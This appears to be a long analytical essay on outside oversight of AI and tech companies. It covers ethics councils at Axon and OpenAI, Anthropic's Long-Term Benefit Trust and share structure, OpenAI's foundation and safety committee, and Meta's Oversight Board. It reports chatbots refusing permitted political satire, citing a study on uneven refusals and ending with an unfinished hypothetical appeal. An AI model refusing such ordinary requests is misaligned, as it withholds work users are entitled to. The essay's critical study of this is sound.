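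In spring 2022 Axon asked its AI ethics board about a limited trial in which police would use drones carrying Tasers, and a majority advised against it. In early June, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much larger plan to station such drones in schools. Schuett and colleagues note that Axon had not consulted the board on this plan first. Nine of the board's 11 members resigned.

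Axon paused the project within days. The resignations gave newspapers a clear story and may have contributed to the pause, but the plan was drawing heavy criticism anyway, so it is hard to say how much they added. They also effectively ended the board, which left Axon free to set narrower terms for its successor. Late in 2022 the company announced a replacement, the Ethics & Equity Advisory Council, which gives feedback on "a limited number of products".

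### OpenAI's council and sexual content in ChatGPT

On 14 October 2025, OpenAI introduced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* lists eight members, from fields including psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction. None was an expert in suicide prevention, according to the headline of *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included*.

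OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) promises council members regular check-ins and recurring meetings on sensitive subjects. The company had already consulted some of them informally about parental controls. They helped OpenAI choose which controls to build first, and their comments changed the tone of the messages it sends when a teenager may be in distress.

Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. He had not warned his staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. In January 2026 OpenAI briefed the council on the planned "adult mode". The members unanimously objected, although OpenAI had already told them it meant to go ahead. They argued that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot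 and that minors would find a way to use it. One member, thinking of users who had killed themselves after growing attached to ChatGPT, said the company risked building a "sexy suicide coach".

The fear about minors was reasonable. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's age-detection system at one point misclassified about 12 per cent of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, about 12 million would pass as adults at that rate. The company also struggled to allow erotica while blocking scenes of abuse.

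OpenAI postponed the feature in early March and put it on hold indefinitely later that month. It is unclear how much the council contributed. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) includes advisers among those who pushed back, but heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode*, citing the Financial Times, reports that criticism from investors and resistance inside the company were decisive. Gus Hurwitz, a law and technology scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, told Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) that he would see it first as "a pure business decision". In the same few days, OpenAI had closed its video app Sora and scaled back its shopping feature, apparently to prepare to go public.

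Hurwitz is probably right about the main cause. The council's January objection did not stop the project, and the company retreated only after other pressures had built up. Still, a unanimous warning from OpenAI's own experts must have been useful to employees and investors who already had doubts, especially once newspapers reported it. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported from Brazil that in September 2026 the feature still had no launch date and ChatGPT's restrictions remained in force.

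OpenAI's web page on the council now lists six members. Sara Johansen of Stanford and Andrew Przybylski of Oxford are no longer listed, and the page gives no reason.

### Timing, publication and resignation

Advice is easiest to follow before a company has announced anything. Once Altman had publicly promised erotica, backing down would embarrass him, and the council could offer him nothing in return. Axon did ask its board early about its first drone plan, but in a way this makes its conduct look worse, because it knew what most of the board thought when it announced the second. A company could reduce this problem by listing in the council's terms the kinds of decision it must bring to the members before announcing them. None of the four councils seems to have had such a rule that worked when it was needed.

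The right to publish matters almost as much. DeepMind's reviewers and Axon's board issued reports under their own names, so anyone could compare their advice with what each company did next. OpenAI promised only to keep "sharing what comes out of this work", and the public learned of the January objection from a newspaper. The freedom to publish can make managers more careful about what they reveal, which may be one reason DeepMind's reviewers came to doubt their access. But if members cannot publish, the company can cite their names publicly and ignore their warnings without the public knowing.

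Resignation is the one penalty that members can impose without anyone's permission. It puts the most pressure on a company when many members leave together over a single decision that the public can understand, as at Axon. One member who leaves over a technical disagreement will probably get little attention. Acquisti's departure from Google's council mattered because employees were already in revolt. Members who resign lose their access and can no longer object to the next plan, so threatening to resign may be more effective than resigning, but only while managers believe the threat and care about the publicity. The threat was no use to DeepMind's reviewers, because the company closed their panel by reorganising the business.

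### The charge of ethics washing

Critics suspect that many councils exist mainly for show. A company benefits from the members' reputations as soon as it announces them, even if it never takes their advice, and legislators may conclude that the problem is being handled. OpenAI's council fits this criticism well. The company presented eight experts on healthy relationships with AI, and within hours its chief executive announced a product that all eight would oppose.

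Defenders can reply that private advice influences decisions that no public rule would cover. OpenAI's advisers, for example, improved the tone of messages to parents of distressed teenagers, which no legislature is likely to prescribe. Erotica for adults is legal in many countries, so a law may not stop a company from selling it through a chatbot that lonely people have come to love. Advisers can also see a product while engineers are still designing it, perhaps years before a regulator hears of it. Managers will speak more frankly about unfinished plans if they do not expect them to become public.

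This reply is sound but limited, and it is hard to check because outsiders usually can't see when private advice has worked. Better wording for a message is also a small concession. A stronger test is whether a company has ever given up something it wanted to sell because its council objected. OpenAI's retreat from erotica does not clearly pass this test, because the company had many other reasons for it.

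In 2019, Axon's ethics board advised in a public report that face recognition was not reliable enough for police body cameras. The company agreed not to sell it for that purpose, although no federal law prohibited such sales. It held back for six years, including more than three after most of the board had resigned. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that compare faces with a watch list.

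## Trusts and nonprofits that choose a company's directors

Managers can ignore an advisory council but not a body that chooses the company's directors, because the directors hire and can dismiss the chief executive. Whoever appoints the directors therefore has indirect power over the chief executive's decisions. In an ordinary company, the shareholders choose the directors, and most shareholders want a return on their money. Anthropic and OpenAI have each given much of the power to choose directors to a body with a public mission.

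### Why change who appoints the directors

The clearest statement of the reasoning is Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Under American company law, only shareholders can elect, remove and sue directors, and companies often pay directors in shares. Outsiders, such as people harmed by a factory's pollution, have no such power over a company and no contract through which to charge it for harm. Anthropic thinks AI may affect outsiders more than any earlier technology, for better and worse, and that the usual rules will therefore serve them especially badly.

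Anthropic's first remedy was its legal form, the public benefit corporation. Directors of this kind of profit-making company must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Directors can cite this duty if investors sue them for voting to delay a profitable model. But the public still cannot sue or remove directors, even if they vote to rush out a dangerous model, and Anthropic acknowledged that the form was not enough.

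Anthropic therefore added a purpose trust, which serves a stated aim rather than named beneficiaries. The trust has the same aim as the company. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) treats this addition as Anthropic's main innovation, since many companies are already public benefit corporations. Because the trust has no beneficiaries who could sue careless trustees, its terms give that right to the company and to groups of large, long-standing shareholders. The public cannot enforce the trustees' duty.

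### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The offering and a private sale to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, raised about $119.5 billion, according to Anthropic (2026). The buyers received very little voting power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator on 26 October, lists five classes of stock. Lichtenberg (2026) explains most of them in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

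| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General matters, with at most 49.9 per cent of the vote between them | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1 per cent of the vote | No |
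| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Choice and removal of a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters | No |

The trustees use their single Class T share to fill four of the board's seven seats. The founders' single share has no vote on those four, but it decides the other three and almost everything else that goes to a shareholder vote. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* lists the founders' three directors as Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela, the company's president and board chair; and a third person whom the company had yet to name. Anthropic warned buyers of Class A shares that they generally would not affect the outcome of any vote.

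The founders vote their share as a bloc. If most of them cannot agree, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of Class A holders. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in their company for 90 days, whereas the Class T share has no expiry date. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that directors will serve staggered three-year terms after the founders' share disappears. Companies once used staggered terms to stop hostile takeovers, because a buyer who wins one election gets only a third of the board.

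### The trustees and the directors they chose

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so they can drop a colleague by not re-electing them. They have no financial stake in the company. When the trust appointed the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar in January 2026, Anthropic (2026) described trustees as choosing new members "in consultation with Anthropic". The company therefore has some say in who oversees it, although the 2023 account mentions only a vote of the trustees.

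The trust's membership has changed quickly. By October 2026 the only founding trustee left was its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Lichtenberg lists three others: Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Cuéllar is not on the list, and the fifth seat was empty. Bernanke had joined in June and Stubbs in October, so half of the trustees had served for a few months or less.

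The trustees have chosen four directors since 2023: Jay Kreps, a technology executive; Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis; and apparently Chris Liddell, a former White House official. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) inferred by elimination that the trust chose Liddell. Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's committee on safety and risk, so the trust's appointees see those questions early.

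Kreps resigned in May 2026, a few weeks after Narasimhan joined, so the trust's four seats were all filled for only those few weeks. The trustees had still not replaced him in late October. This vacancy mattered more than most because it left the board evenly split. When loops described the board in early October, it had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by others, and the company's September certificate of incorporation lets the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties. The trustees formally controlled the board, but Amodei could have defeated their directors even if they had all voted together.

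### A launch the trustees oppose

Suppose Anthropic's managers plan to release a new model next month, and the trustees believe it could help someone make a biological weapon.

The trustees would first have to find out about the release. Anthropic must notify them before certain actions that could greatly change the company or its business. loops gives two examples, transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares, and an ordinary launch to customers is neither of these. The trustees advise the board and senior managers, so they would probably hear about a major model anyway, but they might not see the test results that worry Anthropic's engineers.

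Anthropic's own 2023 account describes the trustees receiving notice of drastic actions but mentions no veto. The trustees could then object in private. Managers would have to take this more seriously than an advisory council's objection, because the trustees choose most of the board, but they could still refuse. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the registration statement explicitly denies the trustees authority over daily management and strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a translation of a Wall Street Journal report, describes the trust as able to block important decisions, which it probably can do through its directors.

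The trustees would next try to persuade the four directors they chose to call a board vote on the launch, where four of the seven votes would be enough to stop it. But the directors don't have to follow the trustees' wishes. They have a legal duty to weigh the public purpose against shareholders' interests, and could honestly conclude that the company should release the model. Narasimhan, for instance, might think its value for drug research outweighed the danger.

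If the directors would not act, the trustees could replace them. *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, describes a way the company could resist. One of the trust's four seats is "designated". When the trustees fill that seat, or remove its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee, which includes Daniela Amodei, can withhold approval and send the matter to a vote of employees. A disagreement over a launch is not misconduct, so the committee could contest a removal made for that reason.

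The check covers one seat, which the trust needs for its majority. With only three reliable directors out of seven, the trustees would need to win over a director the founders had chosen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which is right if the three trust directors are outnumbered. The founders cannot do so alone, because if employees sided with the trustees, the new director would take the seat, and the majority could delay the model and dismiss Dario Amodei if he released it anyway.

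Shareholders might also be able to change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. In 2023 Anthropic described "failsafe" provisions that allow this if a large enough supermajority of shareholders agrees. The required share rises as the trust gains power, and earlier reports put it at 85 per cent. If these votes are counted in the same way as other shareholder votes, the founders can now block any such change with their 50.1 per cent. To pass one at the 85 per cent threshold, they would need about 70 per cent of the remaining votes, a few of which they also hold. loops found no such provision in the September certificate, which requires the trustees' agreement even to convert the trust's share to an ordinary one. Any such provision would have to be in the trust agreement, which was unpublished at the time.

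The trustees' biggest problem in this example is lack of time. They had left Kreps's seat empty for five months, and a launch can be weeks away. Unless they had a willing candidate ready, managers could release the model before the trustees had changed any votes on the board. They would do better to choose cautious directors years in advance, and Anthropic seems to have designed the trust for this. It wanted the trustees to ensure that the company's leaders had reason to check future models carefully for catastrophic risks, even if that meant being second to market. It did not expect the trustees to intervene in ordinary commercial decisions.

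### What critics of the trust want to know

Critics complained most about secrecy. In October 2026, before the registration statement came out, Bilanz called the trust opaque and noted that Anthropic had not disclosed the provisions that govern it. loops wanted the company to publish both the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement, which might oblige the trustees to appoint directors in certain ways. Outsiders cannot tell how independent the trustees are until they can read such documents. Few of the commercial reasons that can justify keeping a contract secret apply to the rules of a body that exists to protect the public.

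Anthropic responds to suspicion about the override by calling the trust an experiment. It wrote in 2023 that few people get something like this right at the first attempt, so shareholders need a way to repair it, and that it was not yet offering the trust as a model for others. In its October filing, it similarly cites a need to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". If someone with no commitment to the mission ever acquired the trust's share, directors would still have to follow the provisions on public benefit. This reply is reasonable up to a point, because trustees can make mistakes too, and a structure that nobody could amend would be alarming in a company this powerful. But calling the trust an experiment is also a reason to publish the exact terms of the failsafe, because people need to know them to judge how well it is designed.

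Mowshowitz has a different worry, that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The founding trustees included Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher. None of the four serving in October 2026 is known mainly for work on AI safety, although Anthropic lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise trustees should have. But choosing good directors takes judgement about people more than technical knowledge, and the former central banker among them has seen what happens when competing firms all take the same risk. The gap in safety expertise would matter more if the trustees had to judge whether a particular model was safe.

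Because the trust controls most of Anthropic's board, the company counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and need not have an independent nominating committee. Anthropic used that exemption to put its president on the committee, so a senior manager can help contest the trust's choice of director.

### The weekend OpenAI's board lost

OpenAI's directors have used the power that Anthropic's trustees hold in reserve. On 17 November 2023 they dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Their legal position was very strong, because they were the board of a nonprofit that controlled the business and investors had no vote over who sat on it.

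Altman returned four days later. An employee revolt and pressure from investors brought him back, and most of the directors who had removed him then left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). More than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to resign and follow Altman to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. The directors had the power to dismiss Altman, but they could not run the company without staff or computers. They also gave very little public explanation, so employees had little reason to take their side.

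People still disagree about the reason for the dismissal. heise's *OpenAI founds independent body* repeats reports that linked it to safety, but an outside law firm that reviewed the affair for OpenAI found a breakdown of trust and no concern about product safety. The crisis is therefore an imperfect guide to what would happen if a board stopped a dangerous model. Employees who had seen the test results might accept a three-month delay much more readily than the sudden loss of a popular chief executive. Many OpenAI employees also held equity that depended on the company's survival, as employees at Anthropic do.

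Anthropic's employee vote looks quite sensible given what happened at OpenAI, where staff overruled the board by threatening to leave. A formal ballot on one director would at least make both sides argue their case first. But the vote also gives employees, who work for the chief executive and own shares in the company, the final say over the trust's board majority.

### The foundation and the two attorneys general

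In late 2024 OpenAI proposed a plan to convert its business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. Former employees and other critics objected, and in May 2025 OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. The conversion still needed acceptance from the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. Both supervise charities and could have gone to court to protect the nonprofit's assets.

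They let the plan go ahead on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26 per cent of the new company, OpenAI Group, a stake then worth roughly $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the rest. The foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them at any time. On paper, this gives it more control than Anthropic's trust has, because its power covers every board seat.

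OpenAI gave undertakings in return, which Delaware recorded in a statement of no objection and California in a signed memorandum. These are the main ones:

- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee stays with the foundation and can require changes, up to halting a release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds.
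- The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board and not on the company's, but may attend the company's board meetings as an observer.
- Within a year, the foundation must have at least two directors who do not sit on the company's board.
- OpenAI must notify the attorneys general before it makes significant changes to its governance.

The first undertaking bars OpenAI's directors from balancing their mission against profit on safety questions. This is stricter than the law of public benefit corporations, which requires Anthropic's directors to balance the two. But it is hard to decide what counts as a safety question. A director who wants to approve a risky launch can call it a commercial matter, or argue that falling behind a less careful rival would itself be unsafe.

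The fourth undertaking responds to the critics' main complaint. When the restructuring took effect, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the board of the company they were supposed to oversee. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the safety committee. The other seven are unlikely to condemn a plan as foundation directors after approving it as company directors. The overlap does have some advantages, because the directors know the business well, and a foundation that learned of everything second-hand could easily be misled, as DeepMind's reviewers feared they might be. Meeting this undertaking would not give outsiders control, since two independent directors on a board of eight cannot outvote the others.

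Unlike Anthropic's trustees, who gain nothing when Anthropic's share price rises, the OpenAI Foundation gains when OpenAI's does. It plans to spend the proceeds on curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI, so delaying a model could reduce what it can give to medical research. Even if its directors considered that loss for charitable reasons, they would be under some of the same pressure as ordinary investors.

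### The committee that can delay a model

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is the only body in either company with direct power over launches. OpenAI set it up in May 2024 with Altman among its members. He left the committee that September, and the company announced that it would become independent, with authority to delay a model's release until safety concerns were addressed. Heise called it "(almost)" independent because Kolter and the other three members, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, all sat on OpenAI's board. None of them worked for OpenAI, which is presumably why the company described the committee as independent.

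The trustees in the earlier example would not need to replace any directors if they had this committee's powers. Its members receive regular reports on OpenAI's models and reviewed o1, one of the company's first reasoning models, before its release. They can tell managers to delay a release, and the 2025 undertakings oblige the company to comply. But the foundation's board could still replace the committee's members, and most of that board also sat on the company's board, so members who blocked an important product for long would risk being replaced.

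Outsiders cannot tell how the committee uses this power. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask for delays until the company had taken certain precautions. He would not say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. Occasionally disclosing that the committee had delayed a release, without technical details, would reveal few secrets and make the power much more credible.

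### How far outside is each body?

Anthropic's trustees are largely independent of the company. They don't work for it, own none of it and choose their own successors, although the company picked the first trustees and has a say in later ones. They can't use that independence quickly, because they can act only through directors, who must make up their own minds. They are better placed to influence what sort of person runs Anthropic years from now than whether it releases a model next month.

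The OpenAI Foundation has more power over its company's board but is barely separate from it, because most of the foundation's first board members were also directors of the company. The safety committee can act faster than either body, but all its members except the chair came from that same group.

The two attorneys general are more independent of the company than anyone else in these arrangements. Voters elect them, OpenAI cannot dismiss them, and they can take the company to court. Because state officials can enforce OpenAI's promises, its structure is partly a form of co-regulation, whereas Anthropic's trust rests on the company's charter and private agreements. But the attorneys general are entitled to advance notice of governance changes, not of new models, and neither office has many staff who could judge whether a model is safe to release.

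## Independent boards that rule on individual decisions

A board that rules on individual decisions hears the arguments about a disputed decision and tells the company whether to reverse it, but does not replace the company's managers. Such a board could rule on a single response that Claude gave a user. Anthropic's trustees can change who runs the company, but they cannot overturn a response.

The fullest working example is Meta's Oversight Board, which covers social media posts, not AI models. Meta, then called Facebook, created the board after Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained data on millions of its users and critics blamed the company for helping to spread hatred of the Rohingya in Myanmar. Kenji Yoshino, a constitutional lawyer and one of the board's 20 members, said on the podcast *Is Meta's Oversight Board a Model for AI Governance?* (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino,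 2026) that the board was "born out of utter crisis".

### The case of the curtain

In April 2023 a Facebook user in Poland posted a picture of a curtain in the colours of the transgender flag, with a caption about curtains that hang themselves. The post was telling trans people to kill themselves. Meta left it up after other users reported it, and one of those users appealed to the board.

Users can appeal to the board only after Meta has rejected their complaint, and Meta can also refer cases itself. Members pick a few of these appeals. Facebook's *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board* (2019) describes the cases they should look for as ones in which people dispute the decision, the company's policy gives no certain answer and important values conflict. The curtain case was not especially hard in this sense. Yoshino thinks anyone who looked at it properly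 would have seen that it broke Meta's rules, so the interesting question was why Meta's reviewers had not.

A panel of five members then studies the case, puts questions to Meta and invites comments from the public. It drafts a ruling, which the board publishes with its reasons once a majority of all members approve. Meta took the curtain post down after the board selected the case, but the board still ruled, in January 2024, that Meta had been wrong to leave it up.

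A ruling to remove or restore a post binds Meta, which has seven days to comply unless doing so would break the law. The board also questioned whether Meta trained its moderators well enough to spot coded attacks, but it can only make recommendations on such matters. Meta must respond to them publicly, normally within 60 days, and may refuse them.

Before he joined the board, Yoshino cared mainly about its binding rulings. He now believes that many rulings only correct mistakes Meta would have corrected itself if someone senior had noticed, and that the board's recommendations have therefore done more. For example, Meta began labelling manipulated media after the board raised the problem in a case about an altered video of Joe Biden.

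### Meta's trust and Meta's money

Meta funds the Oversight Board through a purpose trust created in October 2019. Under the board's charter (Oversight Board, 2023), the trust is irrevocable, so Meta cannot take back money it has already paid in. The trust set up a separate company to run the board. According to Facebook's *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* (2019), the trustees review the annual budget and formally appoint and remove members.

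The removal rule is one of the best parts of the design. During a public consultation, people worried that the company could sack members it disliked. Facebook (2019) responded by giving the power to remove members to the trustees, who may use it when a member breaks the code of conduct but not because of the member's content rulings. According to Meta's page about the board, members cannot be current or former Meta employees, or married to a current one.

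Meta has more influence over who joins. Lawfare reports that Meta selected the six individual trustees, and the Oversight Board's *Board Member Privacy Notice* (2024) tells candidates that the company "currently has an active role in the screening and selection". Yoshino was interviewed so many times that he eventually refused to do any more. He kept asking interviewers whether rulings would bind the company, because he did not want to be a "heat shield for Meta".

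The board's dependence on Meta for funding is a bigger weakness. By spring 2025 Meta had spent over $200 million on the board, according to The A.V. Club's *Meta's Oversight Board sounds pretty blindsided by Zuckerberg's fact-check ending decree*. In 2024 it had promised at least $30 million a year for three years, as Tolomia (2026) notes in *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running*. But it reduced the funding early in 2026 and reportedly planned further cuts for the next two years. In May it added $13 million, less than half of what it had pledged for a single year. That is enough to keep the board going through 2028, but Meta may still cut it off after that, according to *Meta gives Oversight Board $13 million to keep it afloat through 2028* (2026). An irrevocable trust stops a company from punishing its overseer by taking money back, but the company can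 get much the same result by waiting for the money to run out.

### Company rules and human rights law

Yoshino compares the board's method to a court's review of legislation. Members first ask whether Meta applied its own published rules correctly, treating those rules rather like statutes. They then ask whether the rules are compatible with international human rights law. Under the main treaty on civil and political rights, a restriction on speech must be based on a clear rule, serve a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate to that aim. The board might find that users had no fair notice of a rule, or that removing a post was too severe, even if Meta followed its rule.

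It is fair to ask whether a private board can legitimately apply this law, since treaties bind states and no state asked the board to interpret them. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, a law review article, makes this point and adds that the rulings "technically bind no one". The trust agreement, which the Oversight Board (2023) publishes, is indeed quite softly worded. In it, Meta and any other funder commit that they "intend to follow" the board's decisions on individual content.

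Human rights law is attractive because Meta cannot rewrite it. States from every region have argued over it for decades, whereas Yoshino finds ethics written by a company's own philosophers "too subjective" and "too insular". Human rights law has an advantage over the moral advice that AI companies have been collecting, because a company cannot choose whichever tradition suits it. But the treaties are very general, so people who accept them can easily disagree about a particular post.

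Meta and the board disagreed in this way over a video of a speech by Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, who talked about beating his opponents with a bat. Yoshino thinks Meta had an arguable case for leaving the video up, but the board found that it incited violence, given Hun Sen's record, and ordered Meta to remove it.

### Two hundred decisions out of millions of appeals

The Hun Sen ruling in 2023 was probably the hardest test of Meta's promise to obey the board. Members feared that the prime minister would ban Facebook or shut down the country's internet. Meta removed the video anyway, and Yoshino says it has never disobeyed a ruling of this kind. But it rejected the board's recommendation to suspend Hun Sen's accounts.

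In its most famous case, the Oversight Board left the hardest question, what the penalty should be, to Facebook. The company had suspended Donald Trump indefinitely in January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol. The board agreed that Trump had broken Facebook's rules but found that those rules did not allow an indefinite suspension. It gave Facebook six months to set a time limit or write a policy, the Columbia Journalism Review reported, and Facebook set the suspension at two years. A bolder board might have chosen the penalty itself, but then Facebook would not have had to explain its own rule.

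Meta's Oversight Board has issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations, according to Yoshino and Lemos (2026) in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*. *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet*, an Engadget report, says the board has received millions of appeals and can take months over a case. Even if it had received only two million, it would have ruled on about one in 10,000.

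Kate Klonick, a law professor who watched Meta build the board from inside the company, thinks critics make too much of how few appeals it hears. She argues that many appeals concern plain mistakes, which Meta is willing to reverse, and that one good case can change how the company treats thousands of posts. This is a good defence of the board as a source of policy, but a person who appeals still has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of a hearing.

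By the Oversight Board's count, Meta has adopted roughly 75 per cent of the board's recommendations in whole or in part. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* leaves out "in part", which overstates Meta's record. Meta's own *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) lists 326 recommendations that the company had responded to by the end of 2025, but a response can be a refusal. If the board's rate applies to all 326, Meta has adopted at least part of about 245 of them.

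Neither figure shows how much the recommendations mattered. A request to reword a notice counts the same as a request to change how Meta treats heads of state, and a board can raise its score by asking for changes it expects the company to make. Results for users are better evidence. Turner reports that, following the board's guidance, Meta gave users more specific notices when it removed their content after a government complained that the content broke local law. Over a year, the rate at which Meta notified users rose by 9 per cent on Facebook and 16 per cent on Instagram.

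Klonick also heard from senior people at Meta who had opposed the board for years and now liked it. She said the policy staff value it because it does much of their hardest thinking for them. This may explain why Meta adopts so many recommendations, but it also suggests that the two sides have become comfortable with each other, which is a warning sign of capture.

### The changes of January 2025

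Meta did not ask the board before making its biggest policy change in years. In January 2025 it ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed hate speech rules that had protected immigrants and LGBTQ people. It also stopped looking for many kinds of rule-breaking posts and began removing them only if users reported them, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta’s new hate speech policies*.

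The board had no power to stop any of this, because its binding authority covers only individual posts. Members could only criticise the changes afterwards, and that April they complained that Meta had announced them "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure". In its first rulings after the changes, the board let Meta leave up posts about trans people's access to bathrooms, ordered it to remove posts containing racist slurs and made 17 recommendations. Meta welcomed the rulings that favoured free expression and did not comment on the removals, according to The Daily Wire.

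Meta writes the first of the board's two standards, so when it changes its rules, it changes what counts as a correct decision. The curtain post would still break a rule against encouraging suicide, but the rules might now allow a milder attack on trans people that the board would once have ordered Meta to remove. The board can still object on human rights grounds, but if it objects to the rule itself, Meta only has to reply.

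A coalition of more than 250 rights advocates, fact-checkers and others urged the board's members to resign together. Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest* quotes their letter, which accused Meta of having "abandoned any pretense of oversight". The members stayed. Yoshino asks critics to compare the board with what would otherwise exist, and argues that although the board sees only a narrow part of Meta, it still sees far more than any other outsider. This argument is reasonable, but it would justify staying after almost any defeat. Mass resignation might have hurt Meta more, as it did Axon, though it would also have deprived users of an independent appeal.

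Meta also controls whom the board may work for. Members have wanted for years to work with other companies as well, but Engadget found in spring 2026 that Meta had so far declined to let them. Other companies have also shown little interest. When Klonick asked people at TikTok, YouTube and elsewhere why they had not set up boards of their own, they mostly answered that their companies' reputations were not bad enough to need one. Yoshino approached several companies, but they turned him away because they saw the board as too closely tied to Meta and could read its published opinions for free.

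### Proposals for an AI board

Members of Meta's Oversight Board began arguing for an AI version in December 2025 with Carozza and Nossel (2025), *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations*. Yoshino and Lemos published the most detailed proposal in July 2026. They want frontier AI companies to set up independent bodies that review specific decisions and publish reasoned opinions on whether the company has kept to its stated values. Meta's board meets some of their minimum conditions better than others.

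| Condition for an AI board | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|
| Irrevocable funding | Meta cannot recover past payments but can stop making new ones |
| Fixed, staggered terms, with removal only for cause | Trustees can remove members for misconduct but not for their rulings |
| Global representation | The 20 members come from around the world |
| Published decisions with reasons | Anyone can read them |
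| A defined remit that can adapt, and a duty to act | Meta controls how far the remit extends |
| Binding decisions kept separate from advice, with a public reply to both | Meta obeys rulings on posts and answers recommendations |

Yoshino and Lemos also want the body to control its own membership. It is doubtful that their own board does, because Meta has a role in screening. They would accept a body that applied either human rights law or rules the company had committed to in advance, such as a constitution, provided the company could not change them whenever they became inconvenient. They note their colleague Suzanne Nossel's complaint that Claude's constitution has no means of enforcement and does not recognise the rights of Claude's users.

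In September 2026, Nossel's *Tying Tech to the Mast* drew on her time on the Oversight Board to assess what effective AI oversight would require. The title refers to Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast before he heard the Sirens because he knew he would not resist them. A company that creates a binding board similarly gives up some freedom while it is still calm enough to see why it should. On 1 October, the board addressed an open letter to those building AI, titled *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026).

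The board has also started examining AI models without being asked to. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), published in July, covered models from Meta, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI. The models refused requests for political criticism of repressive regimes more than twice as often as requests for criticism of more democratic ones, according to MLex's *AI systems reinforce political censorship, Meta's Oversight Board says* (2026). The board called this "censorship by proxy" but could not order anyone to fix it.

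All these authors have an interest in the model they recommend. They sit on the board, its only funder is losing enthusiasm, and work for AI companies could bring in new money. *What We're Working on Next* (Carozza, 2026) lists AI and engagement with more companies among the board's plans. Most of their evidence that the board works also comes from the board itself. Still, Yoshino and Lemos disclose their membership and call the board "far from perfect". Yoshino also volunteers that a board founded today should have funding from many companies from the start, not just Meta, and he would set up more than one board so that none became too powerful. The Just Security essay also rejects a single overseer and proposes that civil-society watchdogs, academic labs and "user councils" work alongside independent boards.

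Yoshino doubts that AI companies will set up boards soon. Meta set one up only when its reputation was ruined, and he expects AI companies to wait for a disaster of their own, perhaps one larger than the suicides that families have already blamed on chatbots.

### A complaint about a chatbot

Suppose a student living under a dictatorship asks a chatbot for a comic poem about the country's president. The chatbot refuses, although it will write one mocking the president of France. The student appeals to an AI oversight board.

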